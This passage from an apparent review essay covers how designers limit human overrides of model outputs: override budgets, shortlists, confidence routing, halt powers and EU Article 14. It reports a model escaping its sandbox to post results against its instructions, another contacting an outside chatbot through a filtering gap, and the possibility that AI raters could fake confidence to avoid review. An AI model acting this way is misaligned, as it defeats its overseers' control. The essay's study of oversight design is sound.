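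Real reviewers may also use up their overrides too early. Fildes and Goodwin report a consultant's observation that people in forecast meetings adjust more of the products they discuss first. By the end they are tired, feel they have done enough to justify the meeting, and accept the remaining forecasts with little scrutiny. If a team like that had a monthly budget of overrides, it might use them on whichever products came first on the list. Fildes and Goodwin advise reviewing the most important products first.

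Pokharel and colleagues compared their model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis between 2008 and 2014. Caseworkers there placed households in emergency shelter or in scarcer transitional housing. They had no algorithm advising them and no formal budget for overrides, so the researchers inferred a standard rule from past placements and counted departures from it as overrides. Caseworkers downgraded fewer households from transitional housing to a shelter after places in transitional housing opened up. The odds of an override were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. The first pattern is consistent with caseworkers rationing their overrides, but staffing and the mix of cases could explain the Monday increase. The data don't show whether the overrides helped anyone.

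### Why one limit failed and another worked

A minimum size encourages a person with a weak hunch to make a bigger change, because the software won't accept a small one. A limit on the number of changes instead encourages them to drop the hunch and save the override for something better. This is probably the main reason the results differed, and both experiments offer some support for it. The students enlarged their blocked changes, and the vending workers chose better products.

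The experiments differed in many other ways, however, and neither tried the other's restriction:

- **Comparing cases.** The students forecast one product a month at a time, so they had no list of possible changes to rank. A monthly budget might have worked less well for them than a limit per machine did for the vending workers.
- **Private information.** The vending workers may have known things about particular machines, such as that a nearby school was about to close for the holidays. The students had only what the message board told them, and much of it was rumour.
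- **Direction.** The vending company limited only downward overrides. At the companies in Fildes and Goodwin's data, the upward changes were the ones that tended to go wrong. They estimate that preventing even half of the upward changes that should have been downward would have improved accuracy by 7 percentage points. A two-change limit on the wrong direction might achieve little.
- **Motives.** If the vending workers also filled the machines, they may have cut some orders to save themselves work. The limit could then have helped partly by restraining self-interest, even without improving anyone's judgment.
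- **Heavy users.** A limit of two affects only people who want to make more than two changes. If the workers who overrode most often were also the worst at it, cutting them back would raise the average quality of overrides even if nobody chose more carefully.

Dietvorst and colleagues compared a limit on the size of changes with a limit on their number in the same task, and people accepted both about equally. But the size limit was a maximum, and the participants had no private information, so the result doesn't show which limit works better for planners.

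A company could test how limits affect planners' changes by randomly assigning planners to work with no limits, a minimum size, a maximum size or a limit on number. It would help to have everyone list and rank the changes they want to make before the software applies any limit, so that the company can also see the changes that don't get through. If the two changes that unrestricted planners rank highest do much better than the rest, planners can tell their good ideas from their bad ones, and the software could accept the top two. If only the planners with a limit produce good rankings, the limit itself must be making them think harder.

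It is also unclear how a limit on the number of changes would apply to text written by current AI systems. In a vending machine, each product is a separate decision, so overrides are easy to count. When a doctor edits a letter drafted by a language model, the software might count either a one-word replacement or a rewritten paragraph as one change. A doctor limited to two changes could get around the limit by combining ten edits into one long replacement. If the draft contained five factual errors, a doctor who did not combine edits would have to leave three in.

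## Limiting which answers and which cases people can decide

A firmer limit than a cap on the number of changes is to have people choose from a shortlist of answers drawn up by the model, or to send them only the cases where the model's confidence is low. In both designs, the model's own scores determine what people can decide, so both are weakest when the model is wrong and its scores don't show it.

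### How a model draws up a shortlist

In their wildfire study, Straitouri and colleagues built each action set from a model's scores. The model scores every possible action, and the software rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1. The best action always goes on the list. Any other action joins it if

score ≥ best score − ε,

where ε is the width of the list. Suppose four actions score 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. A width of 0.15 admits everything that scores at least 0.85, so the person chooses between two actions. A width of 0.5 admits three. At a width of 0 the model decides alone, and at a width of 1 the person can do anything.

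The same width produces lists of different lengths. If the scores were 1.0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, a width of 0.5 would admit only the top action, because its score is well above the others. People get more choice when the top scores are close together.

The real system also adds a small random boost, typically about 0.01, to every score except the best. Without it, a tiny change in width could suddenly add an action to many lists at once. With it, people's average results change smoothly as the width changes, so a result at one width says something about the widths nearby. The researchers used this to search for the best width:

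1. Split the range from 0 to 1 into two halves and have people play at the midpoint of each, 0.25 and 0.75.
2. Drop any interval whose average result is so far below the best one that it is unlikely to contain the best width.
3. Halve the intervals that remain and repeat, with more games at each new midpoint.

When replayed on recorded games, this search found better widths than testing 100 evenly spaced widths did with the same number of games. The range includes letting the model decide alone and letting the person decide alone, so a well-tuned width shouldn't do worse on average than either. This holds only for cases like those used for tuning.

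### The wildfire game

The 1,600 players each played ten games on a ten-by-ten map of a burning forest. On every turn, a player put out one burning square, and the fire then spread at random to neighbouring squares, more easily where the trees were dense. A burning square left alone burned out after three turns. The model was a neural network trained on 150,000 simulated games. The software greyed out any burning square that wasn't on the model's shortlist.

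The best widths were between 0.08 and 0.12. Players with these shortlists did 29.65% better than players who could choose any burning square, and 2.31% better than the model playing alone. The measure is close to a count of the squares that caught fire, so if unaided players lost 50 squares, players with the shortlist would lose about 35 and the model alone about 36.

Most of the improvement over unaided play thus came from keeping people away from moves the model ranked low. Their choices among the remaining moves added the last 2%. People and the model together still did better than either alone (complementarity), which few of the other experiments on overrides achieved. The gain over the model is probably slightly overstated, because the researchers picked the best width using the same games they used to measure the gain. However, several other widths seem to have beaten the model too.

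The players had no private information, because the model saw the same map as they did. Perhaps the model's scores for the top few moves were too close to mean much, and people's judgement was good enough to pick among them. The game can't show whether a shortlist makes good use of private information, such as a planner's knowledge of a promotion.

### Shortlists for naming what is in a picture

The idea comes from classification, where a person chooses one label from a fixed list, for example to name the animal in a photograph. In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) had a model narrow the list to a shortlist, called a prediction set, and required the person to choose from it.

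Conformal prediction is a way of choosing the cut-off so that the right label is on the list about as often as the designer wants. Suppose the designer wants 90% and has 99 photographs with known labels:

1. For each photograph, take the probability that the model gave to the correct label and subtract it from 1. A large result means the model was badly wrong.
2. Sort the 99 results from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Say it is 0.7.
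3. For a new photograph, list every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3.

On new photographs of the same kind, the list contains the right label about 90% of the time on average, whether the model is good or bad, but a worse model produces longer lists. The designer can raise the 90% to 99%, but people then have to choose among more labels and make more mistakes. In simulations, the best setting cut an expert's mistakes by about 80%, but no real person used the system.

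In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) then tested it on 2,751 people, who labelled 1,200 blurry photographs with 16 possible labels. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time and the model 84.8%. Some participants had to choose from the shortlist, while others also had an "Other" option that let them pick any label. Those restricted to the shortlist were more accurate than those with the "Other" option at every setting a designer would seriously consider.

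An "Other" option lets people choose the right label when the list omits it, but people also use it when they shouldn't. Suppose the list contains the right label in 95 cases out of 100. In the other five, people leave the list and find the right label twice. If they also leave the list in four of the 95 cases where they would otherwise have chosen correctly, the option results in two fewer correct answers overall. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) justifies requiring people to choose from the list on the grounds that letting them leave it works well only if they know when to do so.

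The experiment doesn't quite show that wrongly leaving the list caused the difference. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez report that, with the "Other" option, people answered correctly when the list lacked the right label less often than they answered wrongly when the list included it. Some of those errors must have been wrong choices from the list, which are also possible in the strict version. The direct comparison of accuracy is better evidence.

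Results are more mixed when the list is only advice. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), an experiment with 600 people, prediction sets improved accuracy more than fixed-length lists that contained the right label equally often. But on two of the three tasks, the model alone was still more accurate than people with its help. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) also reports an experiment with 600 people, with a much larger range of labels. On ordinary photographs, prediction sets were no better than showing the model's top answer or its top ten, and sometimes worse. They helped on photographs that the researchers had distorted with effects such as snow or blur, which made the model's top answers less reliable.

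The length of the lists may be part of the problem, since a long list doesn't narrow the choice down much. In Zhang and colleagues' set of ordinary photographs, about one list in twenty needed more than 60 labels for the lists to contain the right label 95% of the time.

### When the right answer isn't on the list

Suppose a sales model that has no data on promotions considers forecasts of 100, 110, 120 and 140, and scores them 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. At a width of 0.5, the planner can choose only forecasts that score within 0.5 of the top score, which are the first three. If the planner knows that a promotion will bring sales to 140, the highest forecast they can enter is still 120, unless they can also reject the whole list. Allowing 140 requires a width of at least 0.8, which allows all four forecasts and so removes the restriction.

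The model ranks 140 last because it lacks the planner's private information. Tuning the width won't necessarily fix this, because if promotions fall in one week out of ten, the best single width will mostly suit the other nine. Straitouri and colleagues suggest varying the width from case to case, but software can do that only from the data it has, which doesn't include the promotion.

A confident error is even worse. If the scores are 1.0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, and the top answer is wrong, a width of 0.5 leaves the person with only the wrong answer.

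Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, worked out how often a shortlist makes someone wrong who would have been right alone. They call this counterfactual harm. A designer can estimate it before anyone uses the shortlist, from past cases in which people answered unaided:

harm = share of cases where the person was right alone and the list would have left out the right answer.

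Suppose people were right in 150 of 200 past cases, and a certain width would have dropped the right answer in six of those 150. The harm is 6/200, or 3%. To allow for chance, the method adds one to both numbers, which gives (6 + 1)/(200 + 1), or about 3.5%. This figure must be below the designer's limit. The width would therefore meet a limit of 5%. A limit of 1% would permit only one such case in the 200.

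The estimate assumes that someone who finds the right answer on a long list would also find it on a shorter list that still contains it. That seems reasonable, but nobody can check it for an individual, because a person can't answer the same question afresh with both lists. Under a weaker assumption that researchers can test, the method gives only a range for the harm, often a wide one.

In tests on the same kind of blurry photographs, every shortlist that left out any answers did some harm, and the most accurate shortlists exceeded a 1% limit on harm. A designer therefore can't choose how many answers to include based on average accuracy alone. A company sorting product photographs might accept a few forced errors in return for fewer mistakes overall. That trade may be harder to justify to a doctor who recognises a disease but can't enter it in the software, or to the patient. The calculation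 also treats every wrong answer as equally harmful.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* found that prediction sets could reduce people's accuracy on a group within the data when the model did especially badly on that group. A guarantee that the sets contain the right answer 95% of the time is an average over all cases, so sets for a rare disease could omit the right answer far more often without violating the guarantee.

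One possible remedy is to let the person help build the list. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) describes a system that uses the person's feedback to form the list. It aims to add answers the person missed without losing ones they already had right. In the sales example, the planner would name 140 first, and the software would remove it only for a strong reason. This protects less than a strict list, since a planner who believes a rumour can also add a bad number.

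A language model could also offer a shortlist, such as three drafts of a letter or three next steps for an agent, but none of these experiments tested that. The options could differ in wording yet share the same mistake. If the model has the wrong fasting time for a cataract operation, all three drafts will probably repeat it.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

Straitouri, Wang and colleagues point out that the best approach can sometimes be to give the person, in every case, either a shortlist of one option, which means the model has decided, or a shortlist of every option, which leaves the person free to decide. This is the same as confidence-based routing, in which the model's answer stands when its confidence is high and people handle the other cases.

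*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested routing on fact-checking, using 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written in reply to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained raters had already judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority of three judgements counted as the truth.

The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict. If 33 runs were usable and 20 of them returned "accurate", the confidence was 0.61.

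For comparison, 475 online workers checked the sentences without help, and each sentence received between five and six ratings on average. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and their majority vote 80.6%, though an appendix gives 84.7%, apparently for the same vote. The AI alone scored 87.7%. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when the researchers used the AI's verdict if its confidence was above 0.62 and the human majority vote otherwise.

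The whole gain came from 280 sentences. In the table below, the first row follows from the other two.

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI correct | Human majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92.4% | 82.2% |
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The gain from routing is

share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those cases).

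Letting people decide 280 of the 1,918 sentences raises accuracy by 280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5), or 1.6 percentage points, from 87.7% to 89.3%. That is about 30 more correct verdicts. If people had also decided the other 1,638 sentences, they would have lost about 170.

People didn't need to be more accurate than the AI overall for this to work. Their accuracy also fell on doubtful sentences, but less than the AI's did. The gain depends on that difference and will shrink as models improve. If a newer model scored 75% on its doubtful sentences and people still scored 71.3%, routing those sentences to people would make the results worse.

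Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it did well on these same sentences, and they had no separate set to check it on. The gain may therefore not be the same size on new sentences. Other thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the improvement doesn't depend on using exactly 0.62.

### What to show the people who get those cases

The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They showed each group of raters different parts of its output. One group saw only the search results and the quotations the AI had selected as evidence. Others saw its reasoning, its verdict, its confidence or some combination, and one group saw two opposing arguments. The figures below are for individual raters on the 280 doubtful sentences.

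| What raters saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.) The AI's full explanation persuaded people whether it was right or wrong, so its benefits and harms nearly cancelled out. Showing the verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also led people to rely on the AI too much. Written warnings that the verdict could be wrong didn't prevent overreliance. Neither did a bonus for accuracy, which the researchers tried with the version that showed the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict.

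Evidence alone was the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy overall. It helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong, probably because a quotation can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it, and because raters had to reach a verdict themselves.

This seems to conflict with Agarwal and Moehring's finding that fact-checkers gave AI predictions too little weight. Routing may explain part of the difference, because it removes the cases in which the AI is reliable, so people see its verdicts mostly where it is least reliable. Help that works well across all cases may be the wrong kind for the doubtful ones.

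In a further round, the researchers collected enough ratings with evidence to take a majority vote. This vote was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences, and overall accuracy with routing rose to 91.3%. But many of these raters could have taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

A later round suggests that it explains a good deal. By then, unaided individual raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Routing with their unaided majority vote reached 90.3%, and adding evidence raised that only to 90.5%, a difference well within chance. On the doubtful sentences, showing raters everything, including the verdict and confidence, now lowered individual accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

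Routing itself still helped the practised raters, who beat the AI on the cases they received. Designers who add AI assistance should therefore keep comparing it with no assistance, because help that suits a new reviewer may hinder that reviewer a few months later.

### Errors the model is sure about

Routing relies on the model's confidence being calibrated. For example, about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence should be right. The fact-checker's confidence was fairly well calibrated, but Jain and colleagues warn that many other models' confidence may not be. If a model gives nearly every verdict with 95% confidence, almost no cases will be sent to people, however often the model is wrong.

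Even when an AI is well calibrated, people don't see many of its errors, because only doubtful cases are routed to them. When its confidence was above 0.62, the AI was wrong on about 125 of 1,638 sentences, more than half of all its mistakes. These errors made up about three-quarters of the mistakes that remained after the best version of routing, which used evidence and a majority vote. People could not have removed them by handling the doubtful cases better.

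Some confident errors are also hard to detect from the model's behaviour. Running the same model 50 times shows whether it is consistent, but if it finds the same mistaken web page each time, it will consistently give the same wrong answer. Several models can make the same error, as the chest X-ray models in Alur and colleagues' study did.

Jain and colleagues note that future, more capable AI raters might learn to sabotage the rating process. Under confidence-based routing, such a rater could keep its work away from people by appearing confident.

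The usual remedy is to send people a random sample of the confident cases as well. A model can't avoid this check by raising its confidence, and the sample lets the designer estimate how many errors are being missed. If reviewers had carefully checked 100 of the 1,638 confident sentences, they would have found about eight errors. The true rate could plausibly have been from about 3% to 14%, which is imprecise but far better than no estimate. If errors are rare, the sample has to be larger. Finding none in 300 cases shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%.

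A sample like this corrects very few errors directly, since checking 100 of the 1,638 sentences would catch roughly one confident error in sixteen. It is mainly useful for showing where such errors cluster. If most of them concern recent events, the designer can send every sentence about recent events to people, whatever the model's confidence. The sample also shows how well people do on confident cases, which the designer needs to know before moving the threshold. After a model update, the designer can use a sample to check whether the old threshold still makes sense.

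The people who check the sample need to be accurate. In this study, the ordinary raters' majority vote was wrong on about 18% of the confident sentences and the AI on about 8%, so when the two disagreed, the AI would have been wrong less than a third of the time. A designer who counted every disagreement as an AI error would greatly overestimate the error rate and might send thousands of cases to people who would decide them less accurately. It makes more sense to give the sample to the best reviewers available, such as the trained raters who supplied the correct answers here, and to have them judge each case before they see the AI's answer.

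## Keeping the power to stop or reject an output

Google DeepMind's researchers could count the fact-checker's confident errors because trained raters had already determined which sentences were accurate. Most overseers of AI systems have no verified answers to check against, and some are there to catch problems other than wrong answers. A restriction that improves sales forecasts could therefore leave people unable to stop a serious problem.

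### What the accuracy experiments assume

The experiments on forecasts, photographs and fact-checking mostly assume that people agree on what counts as success, that the model goes wrong because it lacks information, and that a person's input has the effect the designer intended.

People can easily agree on the right answer when the company will soon know its sales. Agreement is harder in court, where, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, judges may weigh deterrence and retribution as well as the risk of a new crime. Even deciding how much risk counts as "high" is a value judgement. College admissions have no right answer in this sense. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes officers putting together a class that has to meet several competing aims. No later outcome will show that an officer who went against a model's score was mistaken.

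The assumption about missing information fails in several ways:

- **A faulty goal.** A retailer sets its ordering system to keep unsold stock as low as possible. Demand is 100 units, and the system orders 60. The planner knows nothing that the system doesn't, so the honest answer to the adjustment question is zero.
- **A systematic fault.** After an update, the software treats one day's sales as a whole week's, and forecasts 100 units for products that sell 700. A cap of 10 units lets the planner reach 110. A limit of two changes rescues two products and leaves the rest of the catalogue wrong.
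- **An unacceptable choice.** A pricing system recommends doubling the price of bottled water during a flood. Its profit forecast may be quite right, so there is no fact to add and no factor to correct.

Average accuracy can also be a poor measure of the value of catching rare disasters. Suppose one letter in 10,000 would do £100,000 of harm if sent, and a reviewer who can reject letters would catch it one time in five. The reviewer also needlessly rejects 50 harmless letters in every 10,000, and each delay costs £20. For every 10,000 letters, the power to reject saves £20,000 on average and costs £1,000. But an experiment with 200 letters has a 98% chance of including no dangerous letter, so it would probably measure only the cost of needless rejections.

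### Fixed rules and models that interpret

Whether an overseer's input has its intended effect depends on what receives it. If software adds 0.8 times the planner's adjustment to the forecast, an entry of +40 raises the forecast by 32. Anyone can calculate this beforehand, and the model plays no part in applying the adjustment.

If the planner instead tells a language model that a promotion will add 40 units, the model might add 40, 15 or nothing, depending on how it interprets the message. It might also add 40 for a planner who gives no reason, since models often change their answers in response to unexplained objections.

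OpenAI describes a model that was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The task's own instructions said to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the task's instructions and spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access. The overseers intended "only to Slack" as a limit, but the model received it as one piece of text among others.

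The sandbox was a fixed rule outside the model, and it failed too. Earlier models had been less persistent and hadn't found a way around it. A fixed rule has a known effect only while the model can't get around it.

Fixed rules also handle unforeseen events poorly, such as a strike that closes a warehouse. A designer could have a language model translate the planner's sentence about the event into a number, which the software would apply with a known weight only after the planner confirmed it. None of the experiments tested this arrangement.

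### Supplying facts with known consequences

A designer can test either kind of channel in much the same way:

1. Collect cases in which everyone would agree on how a fact should change the output. If a shop is closed all week, its forecast should fall to zero.
2. Add facts that should change nothing, such as a promotion the model already counts.
3. Run each case with and without the fact, several times if the output varies.
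4. Compare the average change with the correct one.

For facts that should make a difference, a simple measure is

response = change in output ÷ correct change.

A response of 1 is right, and 0 means that the input did nothing. Here are some invented results for a model that starts from a forecast of 100:

| Fact supplied | Correct change | Actual change | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| New promotion worth 40 units | +40 | +36 | 0.9 |
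| Shop closed all week | −100 | −30 | 0.3 |
| Promotion the model already counts | 0 | +25 | Undefined |
| A manager's good feeling about next week | 0 | +10 | Undefined |

The model lowers its forecast only slightly when a shop is closed, double-counts promotions, and raises its forecast when someone is cheerful. A designer who had tried only the new promotion would have thought this channel worked.

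The test is nearly trivial for a fixed rule, though it would still catch a field that someone forgot to connect. For a language model, the designer should vary the wording and repeat the test after every update. It also helps to include facts that get in the way of the task, since a model might handle every promotion correctly and still fail on these. For example, the tester could tell an agent halfway through its work that one folder is off limits, then see whether it stops using the folder.

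### Correcting is harder than rejecting

Rejecting an output takes less knowledge than correcting it, because a person only has to recognise that the output shouldn't take effect, without supplying something better. A planner who sees a forecast of 14 for a product that usually sells 100 may not know whether 95 or 110 is the better number, but can tell that 14 is wrong.

A mistaken correction goes directly into the output, while a mistaken rejection delays a good output. A designer can therefore use the accuracy evidence to limit the corrections overseers can make, and still let them reject any output without choosing a reason from a list or having the rejection count against a limit on changes.

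Rejecting an output or stopping a system has consequences. A patient may wait longer for an answer, and if someone stops an agent while it is moving files, the files may be duplicated or lost. In a few systems, such as one that keeps a patient breathing, stopping may be the most dangerous option.

The main objection is that letting people reject outputs freely brings back harmful second-guessing. A planner who wants 140 can reject 100, then 115, then 125, until the model produces 140. When there are only two possible answers, rejecting one means choosing the other, so a judge who can reject "release" can detain anyone. With that kind of freedom, most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than the algorithm. In the photograph experiment, people who could choose answers outside the shortlist were less accurate than people who couldn't.

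A rejection can send the case to someone else instead of producing the answer the reviewer wanted. Suppose a model makes 40 errors in 1,000 cases, and a reviewer rejects 100 outputs, 30 of them wrong and 70 right. The other ten errors get past the reviewer.

- If the reviewer answers the 100 rejected cases and gets 60 of them right, there are 10 + 40 = 50 errors, more than the model made alone.
- If a second person answers them and gets 90 right, there are 10 + 10 = 20.

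The second person helps only if they are right more often than the rejected outputs were, which here means more than 70% of the time. To keep the rejection from becoming an override that two people approve, the second person should be able to restore the model's answer, and it probably helps if they don't know which answer the first reviewer preferred.

A little evidence suggests that a second step need not deter useful objections. Lee and colleagues cite a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues of a child welfare hotline whose workers had an algorithmic risk score. The workers followed the tool less often when it displayed a wrong estimate of the risk, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This doesn't show that the approval step kept out bad overrides.

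Review takes time, so a reviewer who rejects half of all outputs will overwhelm the person who handles them next. The company can track how often that second person restores the model's answer and retrain reviewers whose rejections are usually overturned. That seems better than limiting the number of rejections, since a systematic fault may require hundreds of them in one morning.

### OpenAI's Control Room

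OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers the company's safeguards from training to release, including a power to halt that is separate from any power to edit. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system behind the halt power, which connects to every job that produces model output on the company's research infrastructure. Once someone decides to stop or pause a job, its output stops within 35 seconds. Whoever gives the order doesn't have to say what the model should have done instead.

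The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the halt takes place in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works whether or not a researcher's own program has a way to stop. The delay arises because the system briefly stores the result of each check that a job still has permission to run, and OpenAI is working to reduce that delay to zero. If Control Room itself goes down, the models' output stops as well, so the company loses research time but keeps control of the models.

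An incident at OpenAI shows why a company should test its power to stop a model before it needs it. On 20 September, a research model used a gap in its environment's network filtering to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

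A fast halt is also useless until someone notices a problem. During training, models take far too many actions for people to review individually, so in practice the halt depends on the software that raises the alerts. The same idea applies on a smaller scale to everyday work inside the company. 日本時事新聞 reports that employees who use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, are generally expected to run it with Auto-Review, a tool that picks out actions that look risky and hands them back to the employee.

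### What Article 14 requires

European law will make some of these powers compulsory. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, policing and medicine. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to supply such a system in a way that lets the people overseeing it do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

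- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

These rules don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as screening job applicants. For systems that are high-risk because they belong to products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers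 of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

Article 14 doesn't mention caps, budgets or shortlists, so what follows is an interpretation. The words "disregard, override or reverse" don't make it entirely clear whether an overseer must be able to replace an output or only reject it. On the narrower reading, a company could restrict corrections quite heavily as long as people could always reject the output. On the broader reading, someone must also have a way to reach a different decision. That could happen outside the program, because the article allows measures that the organisation using the system carries out itself.

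The phrase "in any particular situation" creates more difficulty for a designer, because several of the restrictions work by giving people no say in some situations.

| Restriction | Difficulty under Article 14 | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment question or form for single factors | The overseer can't refuse the total | A way to reject the result |
| Cap on the size of changes | A large error stays mostly in place | The same |
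| Limit on the number of changes | The overseer may run out | Rejections don't count towards the limit |
| Shortlist | Every option may be wrong | "None of these" sends the case to review |
| Confidence-based routing | The overseer never sees the confident cases | Overseers can open and reject any case |

The remedy for routing is the least convincing, since people rarely look for cases that nobody sends them. A company might argue that it is enough for a low-stakes system, because the measures need only be proportionate. An overseer keeps the power to reject an output if the rejection takes effect at once and is reviewed afterwards, but can only request a rejection if the output stands until a supervisor agrees.

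The Act already makes it harder to act on an output than to reject it in one case, when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so one person's doubt is enough to block it. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate.

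Sales forecasting probably isn't high-risk, so most of the companies in these experiments could go on restricting their planners as they liked.

### Overseers who don't step in

People with a legal right to intervene may not do so in the right cases. In Sele and Chugunova's online experiment, 292 people doing a prediction task chose between a recommendation from an algorithm and one from another participant. They picked the algorithm 66% of the time, although the two were equally accurate. Being able to monitor and adjust the recommendations raised the preference for the algorithm by 7 percentage points. But accuracy fell, and participants were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were at their worst.

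These participants adjusted the numbers themselves, so the loss of accuracy is better evidence about free correction than about sending a case to review. They also failed to react to the worst recommendations, which is a problem for both approaches because each depends on people reacting to bad recommendations.

Something similar may be happening in Catalonia, where a system called RisCanvi estimates the risk that prison inmates will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes its interface as two buttons, one to validate the assessment and one to modify it. The paper also reports that users agree with the algorithm 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions turn out right. This high agreement could be reasonable if most assessments are of inmates whom everyone considers low-risk. But users never have to state a judgement of their own,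 and the system's assessment probably anchors theirs.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2021) makes the general case against relying on such arrangements. Green surveyed 40 policies that prescribe human oversight and argues that people can't do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look legitimate without fixing them. He would instead put the burden on institutions, requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and then submit its case to democratic review.

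The best reply is that some professionals do seem to correct algorithms. Lee and colleagues cite several examples. Cheng and colleagues found that call screeners at a child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, narrowed the gap between Black and white children's screen-in rates from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. Schechtman and colleagues estimated that about two-thirds of student advisers' interventions at Georgia State University plausibly drew on context the algorithm didn't have.

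Lee and colleagues ran a field experiment at a selective American university. They built two models of similar accuracy that put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, then randomly chose which model's score admissions officers would see for each of 19,545 applications. A more favourable score didn't meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. So the officers weren't just following the score, but they may have been paying it little attention rather than correcting it. The score was also only one of many items in an applicant's file, whereas a RisCanvi user starts from a finished assessment.

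Discretion can also do harm. Albright found that when Kentucky gave judges a recommended default for bail, they overrode it in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, which widened the racial gap in pretrial detention.

This evidence counts against Green if he means that people can never oversee an algorithm, but it supports his demand that an agency show its particular arrangement works before relying on it. His critique also applies less strongly to having the power to stop a system than to using that power to justify deploying a risky one. A company can install a stop button and still make plans that assume nobody will press it in time.

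### When the overseer saw the error

Suppose a doctor has to pick a diagnosis from a model's list of three, but recognises that the patient has a disease that isn't listed. The doctor can't enter it, so they pick the closest of the three, and the patient gets the wrong treatment.

We usually hold people responsible for an outcome if they could have foreseen and prevented it. The doctor saw the error, but the software removed the obvious way to prevent the harm. Much of the responsibility then seems to pass to the designer who chose to build a list without a reject option and the hospital that told staff to use it.

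The designers can argue that, judging by the photograph experiments, a strict shortlist may well prevent more mistakes than it causes, and that no designer can avoid every error. This defence seems reasonable for patients whose disease nobody recognised. It is much weaker for this patient, because a "none of these" option could have let the doctor send the case to a colleague without allowing a free choice of diagnosis.

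The doctor also bears some responsibility. Even with no channel in the software, the doctor could have phoned someone or refused to sign. How much of this we can fairly expect depends on how urgent the case was and on how that hospital treats people who go around the system.

If the software saves only the final choice, the record may implicate the wrong person, because it will show a doctor picking the wrong diagnosis, which looks like ordinary human error. Even a button that only logged disagreement would preserve what the doctor knew and make it harder for the hospital to claim later that nobody had noticed. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a user's post on a European Commission discussion forum, argues that Article 14 calls for checking whether the person could meaningfully have intervened in that situation. This is one contributor's reading, not the Commission's,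 but that is the right evidence to look for.

A reject button can also shift blame unfairly onto the reviewer. A reviewer who gets through 500 cases in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. If one goes badly wrong, the company can say the reviewer could have rejected it, even if a manager complains whenever the queue slows down. Before blaming a reviewer for a missed error, the company ought to give the same cases to other careful people at the same speed and see how many of them catch it.
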